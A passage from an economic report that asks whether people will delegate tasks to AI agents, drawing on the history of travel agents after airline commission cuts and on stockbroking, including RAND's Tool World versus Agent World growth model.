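The argument so far supports delegation, but a program that handled only travel could satisfy it. Gwern supports generality by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a modern economy contains far too many kinds of task for anyone to write special-purpose software for each, and that many of the tasks would change before the programmers had finished. For example, nobody will build a product for persuading a hotel to post back a forgotten coat, but a general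 agent could try to do it.

Since developers cannot test an agent on every errand of this kind, Bostrom's point is strongest for unusual jobs where mistakes do little harm. It is weaker for flights, share trades and tax returns, which are common enough to support specialized products.

Gwern argues on technical grounds that acting makes AI systems more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by predicting moves in recorded human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern accepts that systems that act can be harder to build and need more computing power to train.

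That argument concerns how developers train a system, and a buyer can still use the result as a tool. A Go player can ask a program trained by self-play for its three best moves and choose one. If Gwern is right about learning, the most capable tools will come from the same training as the most capable agents. The training would then matter a great deal for safety, but we could not infer from it whether travellers will let agents make their bookings.

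### Cheap self-service and expensive delegation

People who expect agents to win attribute the decline of travel agents to a change in relative prices. The web made it much cheaper to book your own trip, while paying someone else to do it still meant paying for human labour. The economist Pierre Lemieux explains self-service this way in Econlib's *The Victimized Consumer*, a reply to a *Financial Times* columnist who complained that companies had pushed "shadow work" such as travel booking onto their customers. Lemieux answered that she could hire a secretary if her time was worth more than the secretary's. Economic growth raises wages, which makes personal service more expensive. One of his readers put the going rate at $15 an hour for someone to answer the phone and make copies, and about $22.50 for an assistant who could work without supervision. At the higher rate, a full-time assistant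 costs about $45,000 a year.

An AI agent doesn't need a salary, so it could cost less than human staff. In November 2023 Bill Gates predicted that anyone online would soon be able to have an AI personal assistant, and that software would "change completely" within five years (Fortune, 2023). According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates says AI agents will send a shock wave*, he expected agents to make services affordable that are now too expensive for most people. Even Karpf, who expected agents to become a luxury for "the business class lounge set" instead, agrees that the appeal is obvious. Wealthy people already pay staff to plan a child's birthday party or sort out travel and paperwork, and Karpf would be thrilled to have the same help.

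If price is the main obstacle, wealthy people should already delegate a great deal. The evidence is mixed. *New research*, the University of British Columbia's summary of a study, reports that almost half of 850 millionaires spent nothing on outsourcing tasks they disliked. Asked how they would spend an unexpected $40, only 2% of 98 working adults mentioned anything that would save time. Yet in an experiment, 60 adults were happier after spending $40 on saving time than on a material purchase. In the Los Angeles Times' *Want to be happier?* (2017), the researchers said they were surprised that people who could readily afford time-saving services often didn't buy them. Price cannot be the whole explanation, because even a millionaire who can't afford a full-time assistant can afford a cleaner.

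The economist Arnold Kling asked readers of Econlib (2011) why Bill Gates and Sergey Brin did not employ hundreds of personal servants. One reader, who had made money in the computer industry, replied that he would refuse even free help with many tasks because he could do them faster than he could explain them. He did pay a landscaping company, house cleaners, an accountant and lawyers, who needed no instruction from him. Another reader said that every truly rich person he knew who was still pursuing a career had one very competent assistant, who often directed outside firms. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that rich people delegate largely to specialists, sometimes through one generalist. The AI equivalent would be an orchestrator that calls on specialized services.

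Gwern's *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* proposes a test that weakens the argument from price: people who cannot find a use for AI should ask whether they could give the task to a human who worked for free. Often they could not, because the helper would lack context and explaining the task would take too long. Gwern points out that even busy and important people did not outsource most things. Some remote-assistant firms make new customers take a short course in how to use an assistant. In *Why AI agents aren't adopted widely*, the founder who writes Inverted Passion likewise calls delegation a learned skill, and says he had run companies for a decade before he built a team of assistants.

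AI has clearly cut the fee in the cost comparison at the start, but even a free assistant isn't worth using for an hour's work if briefing it takes an hour. An agent that has read its owner's email and remembers past trips could shorten the briefing too. Gwern spent about $50 a month on language models when he wrote the essay and could not see how to spend $1,000. He said he would gladly pay $100 for each short essay if he could type one sentence and get back a draft that drew on his notes, matched his style and was in the right place on his website. He thought the models of the time could probably have done this if he had reorganized his whole way of working around them.

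### RAND's model of tools and agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimates how much richer a whole economy could become with agents than with tools alone. RAND, an American policy research organization, published the study. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps human workers, with an "Agent World", where AI can also replace them. Output in the two worlds is:

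- Tool World: *Y* = *K*ᵅ × (*A* × *L*)¹⁻ᵅ
- Agent World: *Y* = *K*ᵅ × (*A* × (*L* + *ω* × *N*))¹⁻ᵅ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents at work, and each is worth *ω* human workers, with *ω* between one and ten. The exponent *α*, set at 0.35, determines how much output depends on capital. *N* grows as society buys more computing hardware, and from some year between 2026 and 2030 it can grow faster as computing gets cheaper.

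Technology improves through research, and new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents also do research themselves, and each is at least as productive as a human researcher.

Many of these quantities are guesses, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation covering 2025 to 2045. He ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

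| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 it was on average about 3.6 times as large, though a few runs with explosive growth account for much of that figure. A better guide to a typical run is twenty years of growth at 4.6% instead of 2.0%, which would make the economy about 1.65 times as large. In about 2% of runs Tool World grew faster, by roughly 0.1 points a year, because the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power.

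Most of the gap follows from the definitions, as Sytsma acknowledges. He assumes that the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The population in his model grows by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% in 2045, while agents can multiply as fast as society can pay for hardware. He also assumes that the agents are safe, each can replace at least one average worker, and the economy adjusts without friction. If people and AI needed each other's work, Agent World would probably grow much more slowly.

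Nobody in the model chooses between a tool and an agent. The model has no customers who distrust agents, enjoy browsing or fear losing a deposit, so the 3.8 points measure an incentive rather than demand. The two worlds differ in generality as well as delegation, since Tool World's systems are narrow and Agent World's can do almost any job. Much of the gain comes from faster research, which benefits everyone, so a traveller gets almost none of it by letting an agent book a flight.

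Sytsma also calculates how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for the output lost through 2045. It would have to be worth 1.2 times annual GDP to a planner who strongly dislikes risk, and 2.8 times to one who hardly minds it. He considers this a fairly low threshold if agents carry any real chance of catastrophe.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about whether taste or price led people to book for themselves. Comments under Lemieux's Econlib article provide a small test. Liberty Fund, a foundation that holds conferences, offered the economist Don Boudreaux a travel agent at no charge, but he booked his own flight. It took ten minutes, hardly longer than talking to the agent would have, and he saw all the options sooner. Another economist, Jon Murphy, used the foundation's agent because he had 48 hours to grade 200 exams and 20 research papers.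 Because the agent was free, Boudreaux's decision reflected partly a wish to see the options and partly the time it takes to brief someone. If people like Boudreaux still browse when AI agents are free, reliable and quick to brief, they do so because of taste.

An agent may also sell badly because it lacks ability or access. Better models should fix mistakes such as booking the wrong airport, but a more intelligent model may not help if an airline's website blocks the agent. Shops blocked BargainFinder in 1995 even though it only compared prices. Shahidi and colleagues expect the market to depend partly on whether platforms work with rival agents or exclude them. If lack of ability explains poor sales, adoption should rise with each generation of models, but if lack of access does, adoption should depend more on contracts, payment systems and law.

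People also disagree about which past cases to use for prediction. Travel agents and stockbrokers served consumers, who could spend an extra hour on a website without losing anything to a competitor. Gwern draws many of his examples from trading, chess and war, where the slower side loses. Businesses fall somewhere in between, and they have always paid for delegation by hiring employees. If companies turn out to be the main buyers of agents, what holidaymakers did in 2005 is a poor guide to total demand. It is still a reasonable guide to how people will book their holidays, provided that they didn't switch to websites because of what travel agents charged.

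## Travel booking since 1995

Until the mid-1990s, an American who bought a plane ticket through a travel agent paid nothing extra for the service. Airlines built the agent's commission into every fare, so a traveller who telephoned the airline paid the same price (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Recommendations Concerning Travel Agents*, 2005). People who booked for themselves were helping to pay for agents they didn't use. Between 1995 and 2002, airlines stopped paying agents a standard commission, most agents began to charge their customers, and some of the cheapest fares appeared only online. Because of these changes, few travellers ever chose between an agent and a website on equal terms.

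### Selling a ticket before the web

American Airlines and IBM built a computer system, Sabre, to track American's seats. United followed with Apollo and TWA with PARS, and from the mid-1970s airlines offered these systems to travel agencies. According to GAO's *Airline Ticketing* (2003), a study by the US Congress's auditors, this spared the airlines many expensive telephone calls from agents. An agent looked up flights between two cities on a screen and booked one, and the system sent the booking to the airline.

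The airline then paid both the reservation system and the travel agent. The reservation system charged a fee for each flight in the itinerary, typically around $4 by 2001, so a return trip with a change of planes each way cost the airline about $16 in fees. The agent deducted a commission from the customer's payment before passing on the rest. By the early 1990s the usual rate was 10%, or $40 on a $400 ticket. Agencies that met an airline's sales target could earn a further commission, called an override.

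Travel agents therefore acted for customers, but sellers paid them and owned the booking systems they used. A screen had room for about seven lines, and agents were most likely to book the flight at the top, as the U.S. Department of Transportation noted in *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997). That flight was often the best one for the customer, but its position also increased its sales. Before 1984, each system gave its owner's flights the better positions, even when a rival offered a more direct route at a lower price. Some airlines bargained for better placement by promoting the owner's system to agencies in their home cities. Most agency offices relied on a single system, so an agent who wanted to serve the customer well could still miss the best flight.

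In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the airline industry's regulator, barred reservation systems from ranking flights by airline and required them to charge all airlines the same fee for the same service. United and American responded with uniform fees that raised some airlines' costs by as much as 264% on United's Apollo system and 600% on American's Sabre, according to GAO.

The owners also looked for ways around the rules. Because the rules covered only a system's main display, some owners added biased secondary displays. Others ranked flights by criteria that looked neutral but favoured their own flights. Apollo's ranking, for example, relied heavily on how close a flight's departure was to the traveller's requested time. Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express complained that this put United's connecting flights above their own one-stop flights, on which passengers could stay in their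 seats. The Department of Transportation tightened the rules in 1997, thirteen years after the original ban. Bias of this kind can mislead any delegate who works from a ranked list, including an AI agent.

### The commission cuts

In February 1995 Delta announced that it would cap travel agents' commissions at $50 per domestic ticket. Other airlines followed. *The Travel Agency System Today*, a chapter of the 2002 report by the National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry, a panel set up by Congress, found that Delta lost no business from travel agents. TWA restored its old commission rates after settling an antitrust case, did not sell more tickets as a result, and brought back the cap several months later. The cap affected only fares above $500, so this was a mild test of the agents' power, but it gave airlines little reason to stop cutting commissions.

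The table applies the airlines' rules to two sample domestic fares. The sales figures come from GAO and from *E-Commerce's Impact on the Travel Agency Industry* (Hill and Hill, 2001), a study for the US Small Business Administration.

| Date | Standard commission | Agent's pay on a $400 ticket | Agent's pay on an $800 ticket | Online sales around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $40 | $80 | Airlines did not yet sell online |
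| February 1995 | 10%, at most $50 | $40 | $50 | Airline websites began to take bookings in 1996 |
| September 1997 | 8%, at most $50 | $32 | $50 | $0.4 billion of travel in 1997 |
| October 1999 | 5%, at most $50 | $20 | $40 | 7% of airline tickets in 1999 |
| August 2001 | 5%, at most $20 | $20 | $20 | $15.4 billion of travel in 2000 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 | 30% of airline tickets in 2002 |

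Airlines had a financial reason to prefer web sales. GAO calculated that in 1999 airlines spent an average of $45.93 to distribute a ticket through a traditional agent and $23.40 through their own websites. By 2002 these averages had fallen to $30.66 and $11.75.

Agents made up for the lost income by charging customers fees. Fewer than 2.8% of them had charged fees before 1995, but by 2002 the panel expected 95% of agencies to do so on at least some airline tickets. One of its consultants thought customers would mostly accept fees of up to $25 but many leisure travellers would resist $40. The $30 fee in the worked example at the start of this report is between those amounts.

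Airlines also rewarded people for booking online with bonus miles and web-only fares, and Northwest charged $50 for a paper ticket from a traditional agent. Some agents told the panel that they had lost customers to web fares hundreds of dollars lower than the fares they had quoted. Booking fees averaged almost $11 a ticket, far too little to explain such gaps, and the panel concluded that the web fares served to draw customers away from agents. In *Impediments to Agency Use of Web Fares*, another chapter of its report, the panel criticized airlines for keeping some of these fares out of the agents' reservation systems.

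Even a small web-only discount could lead a traveller to choose the website over a travel agent. In the worked example, when the airline pays the agent, booking through the agent is only $5 cheaper than booking on the website. A web-only discount of $6 would make the website the better choice, even if the agent charged no fee.

### Counting agencies and agents

Published counts of travel agencies conflict because some are of companies and others are of offices. Hill and Hill's figures of 33,500 for 1995 and 29,018 for August 2001 are for offices, as their full study makes clear. The panel counted 23,937 companies at the peak in 1994 and 18,425 at the end of 2001. By June 2002 the number of companies had fallen 31% from its peak, to 16,470, while the number of offices had fallen 21%. Mergers probably explain part of the difference, since a merger removes a company without necessarily closing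 an office. The "approximately 25,000" accredited agencies that the Department of Transportation mentioned in 2005 are presumably offices too, since the number of companies would otherwise have grown by half in three years.

The two employment columns in the next table count different groups. The middle column counts travel agents on employers' staffs and leaves out the self-employed. Its figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, published in *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001), *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* and later editions. The last column, from the bureau's *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services* (2026), covers everyone who works at a travel agency, including managers and clerks.

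| | Travel agents on employers' staff | All workers at travel agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 (peak) | – | 191,600 |
| 2000 | 124,030 | 185,200 |
| 2002 | 104,550 | 144,500 |
| 2005 | 88,590 | 125,100 |
| 2010 | – | 92,600 |
| 2019 | – | 107,000 |
| 2021 | 37,190 | 68,900 |
| 2023 | 58,250 | 98,500 |
| 2025 | about 54,000 | 93,800 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* lists 61,500 travel agent jobs in 2025, the latest official figure. Excluding the self-employed, who hold 12% of those jobs, about 54,000 remain, 56% fewer than in 2000. The Bureau expects almost no change by 2035.

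In *How online booking has changed the travel agent landscape*, an article for the booking company TravelPerk, Fernández-Arias (2023) reports that the number of travel agents fell by about 70% between 2000 and 2021. The arithmetic is correct, but the pandemic was still keeping people at home in 2021. Employers had 21,000 more travel agents on staff in 2023 than in 2021, according to the Bureau's survey, which reduces the fall since 2000 to 53%.

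Some of the remaining travel agents may work for the booking websites. In 2023 the Seattle area, where Expedia is based, had more agents than any other U.S. metropolitan area, ahead of Miami and New York.

### The web, the cuts, the recession and the attacks

The panel blamed the agencies' decline on the commission cuts, the internet, the weak economy and the airlines' efforts to bypass agents. It treated the attacks of September 2001 as part of the economic shock. The order of events only partly separates these causes.

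Travel agents lost income before they lost customers. Airline tickets brought in 54% of agencies' revenue, and the commissions airlines paid them fell 28%, from a peak of $6.64 billion in 1997 to $4.8 billion in 2000. Meanwhile, the value of the air tickets they sold grew to a record $83.5 billion. The web accounted for only 7% of all travel sales in 2000. Hill and Hill therefore attributed office closures up to August 2001 primarily to the commission cuts, though they wrote before the effects of the September 11 attacks were visible.

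The recession and the attacks then hit agencies that were already earning less on each sale. Their air sales fell 16% in 2001, to $69.9 billion, and their commissions fell 25%. In the first eight months of 2002, passenger numbers were 11.1% lower than a year before and domestic fares were 11.6% lower. Together these would reduce an airline's domestic revenue by roughly 21%, and the domestic sales of travel agencies fell by 23%. Most of that year's fall in sales was therefore probably due to the slump in flying. (The sales figure probably includes online agencies, so it hides some of the traditional agents' losses.)

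GAO found that traditional agents' share of ticket bookings fell from 67% in 1999 to 46% in 2002, while the share booked through airlines' telephone centres stayed at about a quarter. Nearly all of the lost share went to websites. A slump cannot explain this shift, since it reduces everyone's sales. Travel agencies also shed 40,700 workers between 2000 and 2002 and another 28,500 between 2008 and 2010. Both periods included recessions, but a slump cannot explain why agencies regained only 14,400 jobs between 2010 and 2019.

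The effects of the web and the commission cuts are harder to separate. The first cut came a year before airline websites took bookings, so online sales did not prompt it. But the later cuts were much deeper, and an airline takes less risk when it stops paying agents if it can sell directly to millions of people. JetBlue, one of the newer airlines, earned 63% of its revenue through its website and 10% through traditional agents in the first half of 2002.

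Airlines wanted to cut costs, but the panel thought they also wanted customers on their own websites to discourage them from comparing prices. Travel agents, by contrast, could give independent advice about fares and schedules.

### Whether travellers were worse off

The panel's first conclusion was that "consumers have benefited greatly from the changes in travel distribution". It cited lower fares, better information and more places to buy a ticket. It rejected the claim that travellers needed a healthy travel agency industry and found that the loss of agents had no "adverse impact on consumers", TravelAge West reported. It proposed no law to protect the agencies and attributed their troubles to economic forces that regulation could not control, according to TravelMole's *Report rules out help for US agents* (2002).

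GAO was more cautious. It agreed that internet users had gained, but thought others might be at a disadvantage because they missed web-only fares and could pay an agent fees of up to $50. About a third of American adults had no internet access at the time. They could no longer count on booking through an agent at no extra charge, and had received little in return.

Both assessments give more weight to fares and information than to the traveller's own time. A web fare that was $30 lower but took an extra hour to find was no gain to someone who valued that hour at $30. Most online travellers probably still gained, because some of the discounts were so large. But part of the airlines' savings on commissions came from customers doing work that travel agents had been paid to do.

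Biased displays remained a problem after travel booking moved online. An airline's website shows that airline's flights, and Orbitz, a website set up by the five largest US airlines, left out Southwest and JetBlue, which had chosen not to take part. The Department of Transportation did not apply the rules for reservation systems to Orbitz, but it found no sign of bias in how the site presented flights.

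### Websites as the new intermediaries

The two largest online travel agencies were Expedia, which began as part of Microsoft, and Travelocity, which belonged to Sabre, which American Airlines had created. A traveller who bought a ticket on Expedia in 2002 usually paid it a fee of $5 to $10. Expedia made the booking through a reservation system called Worldspan, which charged the airline and passed some of the money back to Expedia. Some airlines also paid Expedia directly. Travellers were now using a website instead of a travel agent, but they still couldn't see most of the payments involved.

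This business was precarious at first. PCTravel, which the trade press called the country's first online travel agency, closed in 1997 after three years. According to Hill and Hill, its chairman complained that people were treating it "like a public library", looking up flights there and then booking elsewhere. Airlines had also capped their commissions on online bookings, and the Apollo system had raised its fees. Evidently, a loss of income from bookings could close a self-service website as well as a travel agent's office.

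The large online agencies survived because they had wealthy owners and sold enough tickets to negotiate their own terms. Airlines created Orbitz partly because they worried that Expedia and Travelocity would control the flow of information to passengers, as travel agents had before. Orbitz opened in June 2001 and within a few months was the third-largest online travel agency.

Airlines have since won back most of this business. In the United States, online travel agencies took $100.3 billion in bookings in 2025, a fifth of all travel bookings, but handled only 13% of the passenger revenue that airlines earn online, according to Phocuswright's *13% is the number that explains why OTAs need hotels* (2026). Flights make up 20% of the agencies' sales. PhocusWire reports that travellers have moved to airlines' own websites and apps, and that airlines have used tighter capacity and higher fares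 to give them less reason to shop elsewhere. Hotels have not done the same, perhaps because there are so many of them that a traveller gains more from a site that compares them. Booking Holdings, Trip.com and Expedia dominate the business worldwide, according to Euromonitor's *Competitor Strategies in Travel*.

Earlier Phocuswright estimates cover all channels. In 2024, online travel agencies had 22% of US travel bookings, suppliers selling directly had 42%, and offline sales made up the remaining 36%, as Hospitality Today's *U.S. OTAs hit a growth plateau* (2025) reports. That puts about 64% of the market online. (The same article gives the online agencies $108.5 billion for 2024. Since Phocuswright also reports growth of 4% in 2025, it must have revised its figures, and the two totals do not indicate a decline.)

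### Where people still use a travel agent

Human travel agents have kept more of the market than their job losses suggest. Phocuswright put agents' US bookings at about $125 billion in 2024, according to Hospitality Today's *Travel advisors regain influence in hotel distribution* (2026). That is about a quarter of the market, and more than online agencies sold. *Phocuswright Report Underscores Value of Travel Advisors* (Covey, 2026) reports that human agents' share is growing. These figures measure spending, and a $15,000 cruise counts as much as fifty $300 flights, so agents' share of trips is probably much smaller.

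US travel agencies' sales have fallen in real terms by about the same proportion as the number of travel agents. Hill and Hill put the sales of all US agencies at $143 billion in 1999, when very little of that was online. Consumer prices have nearly doubled since then, so the $125 billion in sales in 2024 was worth less than half as much.

Business travel was the clearest exception to the move online. The National Business Travel Association estimated that companies booked less than 10% of their travel through the internet in 2003. Many forbade employees to book their own trips, even when they had found a lower fare. Companies had negotiated private fares with particular airlines, their staff often changed plans at short notice, and their travel agencies kept the records. GAO found that the largest agencies, many of which serve business clients, almost doubled their annual air sales after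 1995, while sales at the smallest agencies fell by 32%.

Employers decided that these business travellers would use an agent, so the travellers themselves may not have preferred one. The employers had reasons that a family on holiday does not, such as checking that everyone followed the travel policy and saving the paid hours that staff would otherwise spend comparing flights.

Phocuswright's *U.S. Travel Agency Landscape 2025* and the reports based on it find that, among people who pay for their own trips, travel agents do best with luxury travel, cruises, long-haul journeys and family holidays. A three-week trip for six people involves many connected bookings, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Booking such a trip without an agent takes a lot of time and the buyer's mistakes can be expensive, two of the factors compared at the start of this report. Hospitality Today's *Who's booking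 with travel advisors?* (2026) reports that the customers also tend to be older and wealthier, and care more about trust and expertise than about a low price. However, Phocuswright's research included a survey of more than 1,500 travel advisers, who may overestimate how much customers value their expertise.

Suppliers' payments may also explain why travel agents survived. Hill and Hill found that when airlines cut commissions, small agencies moved into cruises and package tours, where commissions were higher. Many agents still depend on commissions. Agents therefore survived partly where trips are complicated and partly where the seller still pays them, and these are often the same trips. A cruise customer who uses an agent may prefer to delegate, or may just be accepting help that the cruise line has paid for.

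### How much of the switch was taste

Some travellers liked booking for themselves. In a 2001 Forrester Research survey, people who booked online said they preferred it because they could compare websites and find a wider range of fares. The wish to compare websites fits Shneiderman's case for browsing, but the wider range of fares had more to do with the airlines' decision to keep some fares from agents.

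Travellers also began to switch to websites before airlines stopped paying agents altogether in March 2002, so that last cut cannot have started the move. PhoCusWright estimated that websites sold 31% of leisure and other unmanaged air travel in 2001, when airlines still paid agents a 5% commission on domestic tickets. But by then airlines had been reducing commissions for six years, many agents had begun to charge fees, and websites offered fares that agents struggled to match.

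The fairest comparison between travel agents and online booking would have been with free agents and the same fares everywhere. The late 1990s came closest to that, and in 1999 travellers bought only 7% of tickets online. This is weak evidence that people liked having an agent, because many had no internet connection and others were nervous about entering a card number online. But it makes it hard to argue that travellers had been waiting to book for themselves.

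Leisure travellers began booking routine trips themselves only after airlines had started to cut travel agents' commissions, and they switched faster as airlines made self-service cheaper. This is good evidence that people will do an hour's work to avoid a $30 fee or get a lower fare, but poor evidence that they would turn down a competent agent that cost almost nothing and could book the same fares. Cheap computing could bring an AI agent's cost that low, but its access to the same fares would depend on the airlines, which spent the years after 1995 trying to sell tickets without outside agents.

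## Stockbroking and investment management since 1975

In 1970, an American stockbroker's commission covered three services: advising customers on how much risk to take, helping them choose shares, and carrying out their orders. Customers paid only when they traded, so the advice seemed free, as a travel agent's advice did when airlines paid the agent. The three services have since separated. Most small investors now place their own orders, many leave the choice of shares to a fund, and software has taken over only some of the advice.

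### The end of fixed commissions

New York's brokers had charged the public fixed commissions since 1792. In 1973, according to the financial columnist Zweig (2015), the New York Stock Exchange asked to raise them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, agreed on condition that fixed rates end on May 1, 1975. Brokers fought the change and lost. In a February 1975 checklist (preserved by the SEC Historical Society), the SEC asked firms whether they would "unbundle" their commissions and charge cash for research.

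Small investors gained little at first. According to the Cato Institute's summary of SEC figures for May to August 1975, commissions as a percentage of share value fell 26% for institutions such as pension funds, but only 2.3% for individuals. Rates on small orders rose slightly. Institutions had pushed hardest to end fixed rates, which gave them too little discount on large orders. In *The Day Wall Street Changed Forever*, Zweig writes that brokers often cut commissions by 50% or more, though this presumably refers to particular large orders rather than the average.

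Discount brokers brought prices down for everyone else. Charles Schwab opened his firm's first brokerage office in September 1975. Firms like his took orders by telephone and usually offered no research or personal broker. Average commissions fell from more than 80 cents a share in the early 1970s to about four cents in the early 2000s, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Great Unfixing* (2010).

Discount brokers were winning customers for nearly two decades before anyone could trade on a website. Those customers gave up advice to save money, even though they still had to trade by telephone. A lower price was therefore enough to start the move to self-service. The effects of price and technology are harder to separate in travel, where the commission cuts and the web arrived almost together.

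The web then removed most of the labour. Barber and Odean (2001), in *The Internet and the Investor*, estimated that Merrill Lynch, a traditional broker, handled 124,000 trades a day with 20,200 financial consultants and other professionals, or about six each. E\*Trade, an online broker, handled 283,000 with 2,800 employees, or about 100 each. Merrill's staff also gave advice, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in efficiency. GAO's *Better Investor Protection Information Needed* reports that by mid-1999 Americans had 10.5 million online accounts, and online orders made up about 37% of individuals' trading in shares and options.

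Orders moved rapidly to self-service online brokers, but by 1999 little of investors' money had moved there. At the end of that year, Merrill's private clients had $1.5 trillion with the firm, while E\*Trade's had $29 billion. Frequent traders went online early because they had the most to gain from low commissions.

### How a broker that charges nothing gets paid

Robinhood was the first broker to offer commission-free trading, according to The Evidence-Based Investor, and Schwab and other large brokers followed in October 2019. Much of their income from trading now comes from payment for order flow, in which the firm that fills a customer's order pays the broker for sending it.

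Suppose buyers on the public exchanges are offering $50.00 for a share and sellers are asking $50.04. A customer orders 100 shares, and the broker sends the order to a market maker, a firm that buys from and sells to anyone and profits from the difference in price. The market maker sells the shares at $50.03, so the customer pays $1 less in total than at the public price. If the market maker can buy 100 shares from another customer at $50.01, it makes $2 and can pass some of that to the broker. Market makers like small investors' orders because these investors seldom know anything about the company that the market maker doesn't.

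Payments for order flow are small per share but large in total. In the third quarter of 2025, Robinhood received an average of 18.3 cents per hundred shares, according to Global Trading's *Citadel Securities, IMC paid US$420m for retail flows as options surged*. Schwab received $182 million for 154.7 billion shares, or about 12 cents per hundred. A Moody's analysis reported by Investment Executive found that payment for order flow touched 27% of US share trading and 51% of options trading in 2025. Chmiel (2026) reports in *Remember Robinhood's $65 Million PFOF Fine?* that payments for options orders alone exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

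Brokers depend on this income to very different degrees. In the last quarter of 2025, it supplied 8% of Schwab's revenue and 60% of Robinhood's (31% counting only shares and options), according to Global Trading's *Schwab hikes block trade costs; advisers driven to PFOF, boosting revenues*.

Customers may also pay through a worse price. In the example, a market maker that pays the broker more has less left to improve on $50.04. Ally (2026), an online broker, says in a customer disclosure that it does not negotiate for higher payments at the expense of execution, but that higher payments generally come with less price improvement. Investopedia's *SEC Considers Banning Payment for Order Flow* (2021) reports that SEC chairman Gary Gensler spoke of "an inherent conflict of interest" and considered a ban that year. Payment for order flow has grown since then.

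The app's user chooses the share and places the order, leaving the broker to decide only where to send it. The conflict arises in that decision, and few users could tell whether another market maker would have charged a cent less. Professional trading firms delegate far more of the work to programs, sometimes with costly results, as in the 2010 flash crash and at Knight Capital in 2012.

One of Ally's payment agreements also requires that substantially all of the orders come from people rather than algorithms. If market makers enforce such terms, a broker could lose income when customers let a program trade for them. That gives brokers a reason, apart from customer preference, to favour self-service.

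### Investors who moved from the telephone to the screen

Cheap execution also affected which shares people bought and how often they traded. Barber and Odean (2002), in *Online Investors*, used records of accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996 to follow 1,607 investors who switched from telephone to online trading. They compared these investors with others who had accounts of similar size but kept trading by telephone. The switchers were more often young men with high incomes, and 80% of them claimed good or extensive investment experience, against 64% of the comparison group.

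*Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?* (Corrigan, 1999) gives these figures from an early version of the study. Turnover is the share of a portfolio that an investor replaces in a year.

| | Before going online | After going online |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | 70% | 96% |
| Return compared with the market, before trading costs | +4.2 points a year | −1.2 points a year |
| Return compared with the market, after trading costs | +2.4 points a year | −3.5 points a year |

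Each trade became cheaper when these investors went online, but on average they traded so much more that trading costs reduced their annual return by 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.8. A tenth of the switchers raised their turnover by 109 percentage points or more, while the median switcher barely traded more than before.

The fall of almost six points overstates the harm. The switchers' early success came mainly from shares they already held when the data began, rather than from clever trading, so some of the later decline was probably the end of good luck. Notes to another version of the study, *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (2002), give a better estimate. After trading costs, the switchers' performance worsened by 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points a month more than that of the telephone traders, depending on the measure, or roughly 2.5 to 3 points a year. The main results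 were similar when the researchers instead matched the switchers with investors who had earned similar returns in the previous twelve months.

A harder problem is that these investors chose to go online, and people who already planned to trade more had a good reason to do so. Evidence from company pension plans helps because the employer decided whether to offer web access. Barber and Odean cite a study by Choi, Laibson and Metrick in which turnover rose by 50% at companies that introduced it and did not rise at others. NBER's *Internet Access Increases Stock Trading* (2001), a summary of that research, adds that short-term trading did not seem to increase. The web probably made people trade more, but the pension evidence doesn't show that they lost money as a result.

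Barber and Odean blame overconfidence, and in particular an "illusion of control", in which investors confuse control over what they buy with control over what it will earn. Advertisers encouraged this confusion, as when Ameritrade described online investing as "about control". Visitors to an online broker's website gave a "feeling of empowerment" as one of their reasons for switching. This is a difficulty for Shneiderman's argument that people want to be in control, since control may cost them money even if they want it. Later research, summarized in Macro Hive's *Beware of Trading on Your Smartphone*, found that investors were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy lottery-like assets when they used a smartphone.

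The switchers had already been choosing their own shares, so the study compares two kinds of self-service and does not directly test delegation. It adds to the cost comparison by showing that *m*, the cost of the buyer's own mistakes, can rise as self-service gets easier. Buyers may not notice, because an investor who trails the market by 3.5 points in a year when it gains 20% still earns 16.5%, and may attribute the profit to skill. The popularity of online trading is therefore poor evidence that it served its users better than the alternatives.

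### Handing the choice of shares to a fund

While some investors traded more, far more money went to people and rules that chose investments for the investor. A mutual fund pools its customers' savings and invests them. In an active fund, a manager picks the shares. An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the 500 large companies in the S&P 500, in the same proportions as the list.

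In June 2026 American index funds held $21.88 trillion, about 54% of the total, and active funds held $18.83 trillion. Among funds that invest in American shares, index funds held 63.8%. These figures, from the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), cover mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares.

Households held 87% of the $31.4 trillion in US mutual funds at the end of 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026). The institute's *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees Remained Near Historic Lows in 2025* (2026) reports that the average annual charge of mutual funds that invest in shares fell by 62% between 1996 and 2025.

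Someone who buys an index fund delegates the choice of hundreds of shares but gives the manager almost no discretion, so the manager is easy to check. If the index gained 8.0%, a fund that gained 7.9% did its job, but if the fund gained only 6%, something went wrong. An active manager who gained 6% might have been careless, unlucky or sensibly cautious, and the customer may need many years of results to find out which.

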